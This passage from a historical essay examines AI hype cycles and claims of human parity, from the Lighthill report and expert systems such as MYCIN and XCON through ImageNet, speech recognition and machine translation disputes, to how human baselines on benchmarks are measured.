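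He blamed the disappointments above all on the combinatorial explosion. He found that programs did well only when their programmers had put in a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject. Chess masters easily beat the best chess programs. He considered the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted". SHRDLU impressed him, but it needed a large computer to hold even a slow conversation about blocks, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent anyone from extending it to a much wider subject.

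One machine in Lighthill's survey, an automatic landing system for large aircraft, did outperform people. It was safer than human pilots and had satisfied regulators who demanded a failure rate of less than one in ten million. Lighthill treated it as a rival to AI because its makers had used ordinary control engineering. McCarthy replied that the system had radio signals to guide it and a straight runway that was certain to be clear, and that a machine that had to find a dirt strip and avoid the cows on it would need AI. His reply is a good one, because the system beat pilots only after engineers had removed most of what can make a landing difficult.

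The council said it commissioned the survey because it was receiving more and more applications for AI grants. It also had a problem at Edinburgh, the most important British centre, where researchers were pressing for an expensive American computer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions the council's worries about cost and the "strong steer" it gave Lighthill. That account draws on *What is science for?* by Agar (2020), who studied Lighthill's papers. Agar also found that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems, so he may not have needed much steering.

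Haigh goes further and says that the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. A steer does not prove that motive, but Haigh's account fits Lighthill's later claim that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines".

Lighthill could still have been right about the programs. McCarthy thought that Lighthill had "had his shot at AI and missed", and objected that he had ignored the field's main purpose, which was to study problem solving in general, independently of brains and practical uses. Yet McCarthy conceded that inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published predictions that failed, and he called AI "only moderately successful" so far. He also said that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, which, if true, makes their forecasts harder to excuse.

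### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

Lighthill's report and the 1973 American law that restricted military research are usually blamed for the first AI winter. One textbook says that the British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities, and the loss of confidence in Britain lasted almost a decade. In the United States, ARPA had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of that money had gone to MIT and Stanford, without competition or firm commitments about results. ARPA now attached conditions to its funding, and its support ended for the robot project at the Stanford Research Institute, where Shakey was built.

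Haigh's evidence in Communications of the ACM covers many more people. Membership of the American computing society's AI interest group roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, then nearly tripled by mid-1978. The society as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, so general enthusiasm for computers can't account for the rise. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. In books, use of the phrase "artificial intelligence" stalled in the mid-1960s, supposedly the field's golden age, but grew steadily throughout the 1970s.

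We can learn little about funding from these figures, and neither Haigh nor Muehlhauser gives a year-by-year total of grants. The best testimony comes from Nils Nilsson, who worked at the Stanford Research Institute and later wrote a history of AI. He acknowledged that Lighthill and the American law had caused trouble for basic research, but wrote that the promise of applications had kept up overall funding from government and industry. He called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". Nilsson had no obvious reason to play down the cuts, since his own institute had lost its robotics funding.

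On this evidence, Britain and American research on neural networks both had a winter in the 1970s, but AI as a whole probably did not. AI researchers did become more careful about what they promised. Muehlhauser knows of only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, all based on comparing trends in computing power with estimates of the brain's computing power. The computer scientist Danny Hillis remembered finding "explosive growth" at MIT's AI laboratory in 1974. When he returned as a graduate student a few years later, the simple demonstrations had "turned out to be just that" and the problems looked harder.

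## Why did expert systems that matched specialists end in a winter?

During the 1970s many AI researchers gave up on general problem solvers and began writing programs for one narrow subject at a time. Lighthill had complained that programs did well only when their programmers had put in a great deal of human knowledge. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor, made putting in that knowledge his method. He and his colleagues built expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules taken from human specialists in one field. In a blind test, one of these programs did at least as well as the specialists. The expert systems industry collapsed anyway, which makes it the hardest historical case for anyone who judges a boom by how close its machines come to human performance.

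### How an expert system works

The work started with interviews. A "knowledge engineer" asked a specialist how he or she decided real cases, then wrote the answers down as rules. The best-known example is MYCIN, which Feigenbaum's group developed to advise doctors on serious infections. One of its subjects was meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, and a rule for it might read:

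> IF the patient has meningitis, AND headache and other neurological symptoms began at least a week before admission, THEN there is some evidence (0.4) that tuberculosis is the cause.

The wording and the number in this rule are made up, but the week of symptoms is a real clue, which *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) gives as an example of the program's thoroughness. The number is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly the rule supports its conclusion. When two rules with factors *x* and *y* both support a conclusion, MYCIN combines them as *x* + *y*(1 − *x*). Factors of 0.4 and 0.5 therefore give 0.7, and further supporting rules move the total closer to 1 but never past it.

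A separate program, the inference engine, applies the rules. MYCIN's engine worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism. It looked for rules whose THEN part concerned that goal and checked whether their IF parts were true. If an IF part depended on another rule, the engine tried that rule, and if no rule could settle it, the engine asked the doctor. The knowledge engineer ran the system on test cases, traced the chain of rules behind each mistake and asked the specialist what to change. Because the rules were separate from the engine, the Stanford group could also remove the medical rules and promote the idea of an empty "shell" that other people could fill with their own rules. One system built on MYCIN's shell interpreted lung function tests with only 55 rules.

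This method avoided the combinatorial explosion by limiting the possible answers, which in MYCIN's case were a list of 120 organisms. *Major Lessons from This Work* explained that the approach suited problems with a fixed list of answers, facts from a single point in time, and a small vocabulary that could describe every case. Few everyday tasks meet all three conditions.

### MYCIN against Stanford's physicians

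Yu and colleagues asked a physician who did not know MYCIN's methods to pick ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. Eight people at Stanford read a written summary of each case and prescribed drugs: five faculty specialists in infectious disease, a fellow in the same field, a resident (a doctor still in training) and a medical student. They could use any book and take as long as they liked. The researchers ran MYCIN on the same summaries and added the treatment each patient had actually received to the comparison.

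Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, in random order and without knowing that a computer had produced some of them. A prescription counted as acceptable if a judge considered it either equivalent to his own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Judgments of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases that most judges accepted (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable cause (of 10) |
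|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best-rated specialist by only two judgments out of 80, so it is safer to call them equal. Its score of 65% was also better than it looks, because the judges often disagreed with each other. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN had, while the other four added a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. Like MYCIN, the hospital's own doctors missed nothing treatable, but they did so by prescribing several broad drugs. In six cases where they gave two or three drugs, one or none would have been enough.

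This was a much stronger human baseline than most AI programs have been measured against. The prescribers were specialists with books and plenty of time, and the judges couldn't favour people over the program. Ten cases is a small sample, though Yu and colleagues also mention tests on several hundred others. A more serious limit is that people had done much of the work before MYCIN started. A doctor had examined each patient, ordered the laboratory tests and written down the results. And since all ten patients had meningitis, the test couldn't show what MYCIN would advise for a patient whose illness lay outside its rules.

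### INTERNIST-1 and the whole of internal medicine

At the University of Pittsburgh, the physician Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople took on a much wider subject with INTERNIST-1, a program meant to diagnose illness across internal medicine. Pople built it by analysing how Myers reasoned aloud about cases, a technique Simon had developed.

*INTERNIST-1, an Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) tested the program on 19 case records of the Massachusetts General Hospital, which the New England Journal of Medicine publishes as exercises. In each exercise, an invited expert reasons through a difficult case before learning the answer. INTERNIST-1 performed about as well as the hospital's clinicians but worse than the invited experts. A reporter could therefore have used the same 19 cases to claim that the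 program had matched human performance or that it had failed to.

Miller and colleagues concluded that INTERNIST-1 was not reliable enough for use on patients. Such programs had trouble when a disease changed over time or altered the signs of another, and they could not explain their conclusions to a doctor. In a later test, ten expert clinicians prepared 105 difficult cases for four diagnosis programs, including QMR, which descended from INTERNIST-1. The programs listed the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of the cases, but only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses on an average list were relevant.

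### Why MYCIN stayed in the laboratory

MYCIN was accurate, yet hospitals never used it routinely. The Stanford group had planned to test it on the wards but never did. The group had stopped developing the program by the time the blind test results appeared in 1979.

Its builders gave their reasons in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*. They believed that doctors often chose antibiotics badly, but most doctors were satisfied with their own choices. A doctor who did want advice would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers, but MYCIN was not connected to them. When the shared research computer was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. The group also had trouble raising money to extend the rules, two of its medical experts were leaving,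 and the computer scientists had become more interested in designing a better system.

MYCIN's rules then went out of date. Yu and colleagues had partly credited its success to its up-to-date knowledge, which included a drug combination that had appeared only in recent specialist journals. Within five years, a new generation of antibiotics had changed the treatment of many common infections. Human specialists had read about the new drugs, but MYCIN's rules did not include them.

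The same group had more success with ONCOCIN, which advised doctors on chemotherapy for patients in cancer trials. Stanford's cancer clinic began using it on a limited basis in May 1981, although it had no famous victory over specialists like MYCIN's. The designers had studied the clinic's routine first, and unlike MYCIN, the program fit into the working day. It replaced a form that doctors already had to fill in by hand, and a session took five to seven minutes. Most of the rules came from written treatment plans, so the knowledge engineers needed less from interviews.

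### XCON and the market for rules

Companies paid more attention to DEC's XCON than to either medical program. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed it to handle orders for DEC's VAX machines, which came in many configurations. A salesperson's order might omit a cable or specify parts that did not fit together. XCON's first release had 480 rules for catching and correcting such problems. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, nearly every textbook and magazine article about expert systems credited XCON with removing a long stage of review and testing and cutting delivery times by months.

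DEC claimed savings of more than $40 million a year, but that figure also covered a related system. Some later accounts give $40 million as the total over six years, or less than $7 million a year. Even the lower amount would have been a good return on a program with a few hundred rules.

Other companies wanted the same. Peter Hart, who left research to start an expert-system firm, recalled that a new one seemed to form every week. Feigenbaum co-founded three. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, nearly every major American corporation had its own AI group, and the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 more in development. Two companies from MIT sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the programming language researchers used for most AI software.

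Muehlhauser concludes that the 1980s boom was mainly about useful narrow products and seldom about machines with human-level intelligence, though he calls the evidence mixed. If he is right, the premise that earlier promises far exceeded what the machines could do fits the 1980s less well than the 1960s. Sellers of expert systems offered to automate one kind of decision, and some of their programs could do that. But the sellers exaggerated how many such decisions there were and how cheaply customers could automate them. *Fortune* warned in 1984 that systems that routinely outperformed experts would be "much rarer than the hoopla suggests".

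Governments were more ambitious. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could hold conversations, translate languages, interpret pictures and reason. Feigenbaum argued that it was a threat to American industry and campaigned for a national programme on the scale of the space shuttle. In 1983 DARPA, the military research agency formerly called ARPA, started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which eventually cost about $1 billion. Its planners assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and mainly needed faster computers. One of the tests was a self-driving military vehicle. Britain and the European Community also set up their own programmes.

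### The panel of 1984 and what followed

At the American AI association's 1984 conference, Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who designed XCON) introduced a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI". He described a worst case for the next five years, which he considered unlikely. The Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse because its vehicles failed to move, the Fifth Generation would lead nowhere, every start-up would fail, and large companies would lose interest. Nobody would be able to get money for AI, and researchers would rename their projects. He said some people called this the "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war.

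Events mostly followed this description, though Haigh goes a little too far in saying they happened "just as described". The market for Lisp machines, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed in 1987. At the end of that year DARPA abandoned its autonomous vehicle, and a new head of its computing office made deep cuts in AI. Japan's project ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals, but it had run for its planned decade. Several of the best-known companies also outlived McDermott's deadline. Senator records that Carnegie Group and Inference Corporation lasted until other firms bought them in the late 1990s, and that Intellicorp did not sell its assets until 2019.

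DARPA's Strategic Computing programme failed to keep its promises, but it had some useful results. It paid for early work on driverless vehicles at Carnegie Mellon, which later projects built on. It also produced DART, a planning tool that the American military used to organise transport in the Gulf War. By some accounts, DART saved as much money as DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years, which would make the programme a good investment.

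The winter was long, though uneven. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, between 1995 and 2010. By 2010, books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as they had at the peak. At an annual conference for AI applications in use, the number of papers fell from 30 in 1989 to 17 in 1995, and only one of the 17 had "expert" in its title. Yet AI became a standard part of American computer science degrees during the same years, and in South Korea AI publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

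### What caused the collapse?

Expert systems were brittle, meaning they became unreliable at or beyond the limits of what their rules covered. A specialist usually notices an unfamiliar case and asks a colleague, but a rule-based program lacked the general knowledge to recognize such a case and could not learn from it afterwards. A test like MYCIN's could not measure this gap between program and human performance because it included only patients whose cases fell within the program's subject.

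Upkeep was the larger problem for customers. DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules and software for all its expert systems, which numbered about 40 by 1988. If each employee cost $100,000 a year, a generous guess for the time, the total was about $6 million. DEC could easily afford that if its savings really were $40 million, but most firms had no equivalent of XCON. DuPont's 100 systems saved an estimated $10 million a year, or $100,000 each, so one full-time maintainer per system would have cancelled the benefit. Small programs were worth having only if somebody could maintain them in their spare time. A shortage of AI specialists had also pushed up wages, and these specialists were even scarcer than the experts whom companies had bought the software to replace.

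The companies that sold shells had misjudged which part of an expert system would cost the most. An inference engine was fairly easy to write, and by the end of the boom one could run on a personal computer. Most of the money went into collecting the rules each customer needed for its own business. Senator reports that customers wanted finished systems for particular industries, while the best-known companies offered tools and consultants.

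The makers of Lisp machines failed for a different reason. General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun sold in much larger numbers, and their makers could improve them faster and charge far less. These workstations soon ran AI software well enough that nobody needed a special machine. Better expert systems would not have prevented the losses of investors in Lisp machines, because even a program twice as good as MYCIN would have run on the cheaper workstations too.

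Even a perfect program could also have had little effect on a customer's costs. Senator points out that diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's work. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes up 10% of the day. A program that diagnosed every patient instantly and correctly would let the doctor see only about 11% more patients, since the other 90% of the work would remain. In large companies, work often ran through a shared database, and a separate expert system was a nuisance until somebody connected it. Database makers, including Oracle, eventually added rules to their own products, and many firms went on using the technique without buying anything called an expert system.

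Some of the cuts also had political causes. Haigh mentions the Reagan administration's budget reductions as one reason DARPA scaled back. But expert systems would probably have disappointed most buyers even without those cuts, because every company that tried to copy DEC faced the same problem of upkeep.

### One task or many?

Believers in the present boom can argue that language models differ in kind from MYCIN because they are close to human performance at a great many tasks, not just one. This is partly right. Each expert system needed its own interviews, rules and maintainers, so a company that wanted to automate a hundred decisions had to pay for a hundred systems. DuPont did so, but none of its programs could use what another contained. A single program that handles all hundred tasks spreads its upkeep across them, and it meets fewer cases outside its scope, where it could fail.

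Researchers in the 1980s knew that expert systems lacked breadth and tried to add it by hand. Doug Lenat started Cyc because he thought a program with enough everyday knowledge could learn the rest by reading books and newspapers. He estimated that people would first need to spend about 2,000 years of labour entering facts. By the company's count, its staff have since put in that much work. Cyc now has 30 million rules and people are still developing it, but it never became able to learn on its own as Lenat had planned. Haigh suggests this was partly because nobody could make so much knowledge consistent. INTERNIST-1 had a similar difficulty on a smaller scale. It covered far more of medicine than MYCIN but fell short of the best doctors. A single system that is both broad and close to specialists in performance would therefore be something the 1980s never had.

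Breadth helps less against the other causes. If a person prepares the facts for each of a hundred tests, all the tests leave out the same part of the work, so they are not a hundred independent pieces of evidence. Breadth would not have protected the makers of Lisp machines from competition from Sun. A version of MYCIN that covered every branch of medicine would still have required a doctor to spend half an hour at a terminal, typing in laboratory results from another computer.

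## What came of the claims of human parity between 1997 and 2019?

Expert systems went out of fashion, but researchers kept building machines to rival people at particular tasks. Between 1997 and 2019 they announced success at chess, a television quiz, the board game Go, naming objects in photographs, transcribing telephone calls and translating news. The claims about games were easy to check because a game has a winner. The rest were claims of human parity, meaning that a machine's score equals the human baseline on one benchmark. Their reliability depended on how well researchers had measured human performance.

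### Games

In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the reigning world champion, by 3½ points to 2½, so the human baseline was strong. Six games is a small sample, and Kasparov had won a match against an earlier version the year before, but later chess programs were clearly stronger than the best human players.

Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that researchers mastered chess only with techniques that had little relevance to other tasks. Chess suits a searching program unusually well because it has three advantages that a sales office lacks: the board shows almost everything there is to know about a position, the rules never change, and the program can work out exactly what each move will do.

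Watson, IBM's next famous machine, seemed easier to reuse. In 2011 it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful contestants ever on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* The clues were full of puns and covered almost any subject, so the contest tested a much wider range of knowledge than chess did. After the victory, IBM tried to build a healthcare business around Watson and, according to Haigh, lost billions. In 2022 it sold much of the business to an investment firm.

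*Jeopardy!* lacks most of what makes medicine hard. Each clue has one short answer that somebody has already published, and a contestant who is unsure can stay silent. Doctors have to do something for every patient, often with incomplete records, and specialists may disagree about what is right, as the judges in the MYCIN test did. Watson's win over two quiz champions was therefore weak evidence of how it would do in a hospital. IBM may also have managed the business badly.

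DeepMind, a British company that Google bought in 2014, achieved more through its work on games. Its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, using neural networks that had learned which moves and positions were promising. Go has far more possible positions than chess, so search alone would not have been enough. DeepMind then used neural networks to predict the shapes of proteins, and two of its researchers shared a Nobel Prize for that work in 2024.

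### Photographs

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its yearly contest, programs assigned each photograph five labels from a list of 1,000, and the answer counted as correct if the right label was among the five. A neural network won in 2012 with an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. That result started the boom in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

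Two years later, the organisers published a human error rate in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), relying mainly on annotators who had learned to recognise a large portion of the categories. One annotator got 5.1% of 1,500 photographs wrong, and another got 12.0% of 258 wrong. GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014, got about 6.8% of the first set wrong and 5.8% of the second, so it did worse than the first annotator and much better than the second. The human error rate that people remembered was 5.1%.

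In early 2015 a team at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.9%, and another Microsoft network won that year's contest with 3.6%. The 4.9% beat the human figure by the equivalent of two or three photographs in 1,500. With a sample of that size, chance alone could have moved the human figure by about a percentage point either way. The 3.6% beat it more clearly, but the human figure came from one person doing an unusual task. Few people ever need to memorise 1,000 labels, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) calls it "infeasible" to ask untrained annotators to choose from the whole list.

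Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2020, this time allowing a photograph to have more than one correct label. They tested people on 1,000 images, and a panel of five experts reviewed the answers from people and programs, according to *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022). Shankar's group found that only the newest programs, from 2020, matched the best of their human labellers, so by that standard the claims of 2015 were about five years early.

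ImageNet's official labels had caused part of the problem. Many photographs show several objects, and a program can score well by learning which of them the labellers tended to pick. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels from people and checked recent programs against them. The programs had improved substantially less than their scores on the original labels suggested.

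Technology companies began using image networks in products while people were still arguing about whether machines had matched humans. For example, the networks let people search their own photographs by typing a word, which is useful even if the program misses some pictures. The ImageNet results also encouraged forecasts about radiologists' jobs and driverless cars that did not come true by the predicted dates.

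### Telephone calls

Microsoft claimed parity in transcribing conversation in October 2016. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, used two sets of recorded telephone calls. In the Switchboard set, strangers discuss an assigned topic. In the CallHome set, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like, which makes them harder to follow. Researchers score a transcript by comparing it with a reference transcript:

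Word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words in the reference

The reference transcript is also written by a person. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out that conversation has no other objective record. Some human "errors" are therefore disagreements between two listeners about a mumbled word.

Earlier papers had usually put the human error rate at 4%, but Xiong's team found that this figure went back to a "personal communication". They measured the rate themselves by adding the recordings to the weekly work of a transcription firm that Microsoft already used. The transcribers did not know they were being tested. One person typed out each recording and another corrected the result. Microsoft's system made slightly fewer errors than the transcribers on both sets of recordings.

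IBM had a competing system and doubted the human figures. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, had three transcribers with good records work on the same calls. The transcribers studied the rules behind the reference transcripts first, and a fourth person checked their work. The best of the three did much better than Microsoft's transcribers:

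| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

IBM's measurement contradicted the claim of parity. The machines were a little worse than a careful person on Switchboard, and so much worse on CallHome that Saon and colleagues called parity a "distant dream". They also noticed that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appeared in the recordings developers used to train their systems, so a system could do well because it had learned those voices.

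Stolcke and Droppo (2017) replied for Microsoft in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*. Microsoft's system made more errors on the four unfamiliar speakers than on the others, 7.5% compared with 5.9%. But the human transcribers, who had not trained on anyone's voice, showed almost the same difference, 7.7% compared with 6.0%. The four speakers were probably harder to understand, though four is too few to settle the question.

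Stolcke and Droppo also objected that IBM's team had listened to the recordings 12 to 18 times in all, and that IBM had chosen its best transcriber after seeing the scores. IBM could have lowered the human error rate further by hiring more people and letting them confer, so the right comparison depends on what the figure is for. Microsoft's measurement of ordinary commercial work suits a company that wants to replace its transcription firm, but machines have to beat careful listeners to support the claim that they understand speech as well as people do.

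IBM's transcribers could hear the whole conversation, while Microsoft's heard short pieces of one side of it, as the software did. Stolcke and Droppo thought this might explain the large difference on CallHome, because a listener who can hear the rest of a call gets used to the speakers and their vocabulary. Microsoft's test was fair in that people and software had the same information, but it took away an advantage that people normally have.

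The system's mistakes looked human. At a conference in 2017, Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors pairs of faulty transcripts and asked which one a person had made. The visitors, most of whom knew something about speech technology, were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing. But the system made one kind of mistake more often than people did. On CallHome it wrote an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh" for a hesitation such as "uh" 45 times, while the human transcribers did so 5 times. People rarely confuse these sounds because they have opposite meanings in a conversation. A speaker uses "uh" to tell the other person to wait and "uh-huh" to tell them to go on.

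In August 2017, *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reported an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, the same as IBM's best transcriber. Microsoft's claim of human parity had therefore been premature by less than a year on Switchboard, the easier set of calls.

Commercial speech recognisers made more errors than laboratory systems. *WER we are and WER we think we are* (Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues, 2020) reports error rates of 16.5% to 19.2% for three commercial products on 50 real calls to call centres. On Switchboard the same products had error rates of 10.2% to 11.6%, about twice the best published results. The researchers thought the gap was probably due in part to laboratories usually cutting the test recordings into separate utterances before the software starts, while a product has to find the speech itself. Another likely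 reason was that laboratories adapt their systems to the kind of conversation in the test. Legal constraints kept the group from naming the products or releasing the calls, so nobody else can repeat the work. They also had no human error rate for the same calls, so we can't tell how far the products were behind people.

*Decoding disparities* tested four systems on still harder recordings, of conversations between nurses and patients at home. The most accurate system had an average error rate of 59%, partly because it assigned correctly recognized words to the wrong speaker. Yet Szymański and colleagues also describe speech recognition as ubiquitous by 2020, in dictation, phone assistants and household devices. Customers had adapted to the product's limits, much as engineers had cleared the runway for Lighthill's landing system. The researchers point out that people use short, clear sentences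 when they know they are talking to a machine.

### Chinese news

In March 2018, Microsoft claimed human parity in translating Chinese news into English. For *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) hired bilingual crowd workers, who do small tasks online, to judge English translations of sentences from a standard set of Chinese news. The workers saw one sentence at a time and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0, and a professional translation ordered by the company averaged 68.5.

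Hassan and colleagues defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between the scores, and by that definition their system had reached it. They collected more than 1,800 ratings for each version and repeated the test on other samples, but warned that the result might not hold for other languages or subjects. Careless or unskilled judges make parity easier to reach under this definition, because they miss real differences. The result also depended on which human translation was used for comparison. The official English version that came with the news set, also by human translators, scored only 62.1, so the system clearly beat one set of translators while tying with another.

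Microsoft published its data, and two groups soon re-examined it. In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) noticed that the test set's organisers had translated half of the Chinese sentences from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than text originally written in the language. Toral's group asked two professional translators and three bilingual language researchers to rank the human version, Microsoft's version and one from Google Translate. For sentences first written in Chinese, the human version ranked significantly higher than Microsoft's. For those translated from English, Microsoft's ranked slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. The professional translators saw a wider gap between the human version and Microsoft's than the researchers did.

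Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, used only news that was originally Chinese and only professional translators as judges. The judges compared the human version with Microsoft's, sometimes in single sentences and sometimes in whole articles, without knowing which was which. When they had to say which version conveyed the meaning better, they answered:

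| What the judges read | Preferred the machine | No preference | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |

The difference on single sentences could easily be chance, so even professionals confirmed Microsoft's result under its own test conditions. When they read whole articles, they significantly preferred the human translation. Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, and readers could often spot its mistakes only by reading the sentences together. In one six-sentence article, it called the same app "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Each name might seem acceptable in its own sentence, but a reader of the article would think there were three apps.

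Other judges saw only the English and chose the better-written version. They significantly preferred the human translation, even when comparing single sentences. Microsoft had asked its crowd workers only about meaning, so its test could easily miss clumsy English.

The two groups then combined their work in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). They concluded that the parity result was due to weaknesses in the test's design, although Microsoft had followed what the field considered best practice. They also found significantly fewer errors in the professional translations than in the machine translations. Claims of parity at a translation conference in 2019 led to another re-examination, *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020).

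Microsoft's claim was premature, but machine translation had improved greatly since Carroll's experiment. In 2018, professional translators who saw the whole article preferred the machine's version, or had no preference, 48% of the time. The research system was also much better than the online translators available to the public, which millions of people were using. In Microsoft's own test, the new system scored 69.0, compared with 56.0 for the company's online translator and 54.1 for Google's.

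### "This time is different" before ChatGPT

Investors were already citing results like these to argue that AI would not repeat its past hype cycles. In TechTarget's *Tech experts weigh in on the AI hype cycle*, the investor Marc Andreessen counts at least five earlier cycles and says, "Our assessment is that this time is different." He was speaking in San Francisco at the Spark + AI Summit, which took that name in 2018, so his remarks came a few years before ChatGPT. He cited the 2012 ImageNet contest as a turning point. According to the article, that was the first time an algorithm outperformed people in the contest.

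That did not happen in 2012. The winning network's error rate of about 15% was three times the better human annotator's 5.1%, and also higher than the weaker annotator's. The 2014 winner still made more errors than the better annotator. The first reports of a program beating 5.1% came in 2015, and Shankar's results suggest that those were premature too. The article paraphrases Andreessen on this point, so the mistake may be the reporter's.

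At the same conference Michael Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at Berkeley, said that imitating people was the wrong goal. He wanted systems that do what people can't, such as adjusting a city's traffic lights using more data than anyone could analyse. Parity with people would be a meaningless target for such systems.

Andreessen's forecast held up better than the example he gave. No AI winter followed the premature claims, and according to Haigh, large technology companies spent billions of dollars on research teams and acquisitions and used neural networks across their products. One reason is that the new methods could be reused for other tasks, unlike Deep Blue's. Microsoft and IBM both built their speech systems partly on residual networks, a design developed for recognising images. Hassan and colleagues based their translation system on the transformer, a type of neural network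 that Google researchers had introduced in 2017 and the "T" in ChatGPT. Money spent on one of these tasks therefore helped with others, which had seldom been true of expert systems.

Another reason is that many customers didn't need parity. Unlike the agencies that ALPAC studied, a tourist with a menu or a shopper on a foreign website would never have hired a translator, so a free but faulty translation was better than nothing. A company could also add speech recognition or translation to a phone or search engine that already made money, so the feature didn't have to earn back its cost on its own.

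How close a machine came to human performance would have been a poor guide for an investor in these years. Watson had already beaten the best human Jeopardy! players when IBM began losing money on it in healthcare. The ImageNet network of 2012 was far worse than a trained person, but its error rate was about two-fifths lower than its nearest rival's, and other researchers could apply its method to speech and text.

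## How is the distance from human performance measured, and what does a small distance predict?

Developers have often tested language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. Crowd workers got 34.5% of its questions right, while its creators estimated that experts would get 89.8%. A model that scored 60% would be well above the crowd workers but well below the estimate for experts. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* lists human scores for 17 benchmarks, and testers obtained them in very different ways.

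### Choosing the people

Some human baselines are a single person's score. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a computer science PhD student scored 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. Scores can also differ between groups with similar qualifications. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, one group of specialists scored 81.2% and another 69.7%, so a machine that scored 75% would be above human performance by one baseline and below it by the other.

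Measured human performance also depends on time, tools and teamwork. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 40 strong undergraduates and specialists worked in teams for four and a half hours with internet access. The human score of 35% counts every problem that at least one team solved, so it is higher than a typical team's score. Majority voting can also raise the human score. If five people each answer 80% of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, the majority answer will be right 94% of the time.

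The right group of people to compare a machine with depends on the claim, as it did in the dispute over telephone transcripts. It is ordinary workers if a company wants to automate a job, and the best people available if someone calls a machine superhuman.

Many testers don't report enough for readers to tell which comparison they made. According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, Wei and colleagues argued in 2025 that existing human baselines aren't rigorous or well documented enough to support firm comparisons with AI, and drew up a checklist for better ones. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use. It also asks developers to report any differences between the human test and the machine's, or to explain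 why they have no human baseline.

### "Superhuman" reading scores

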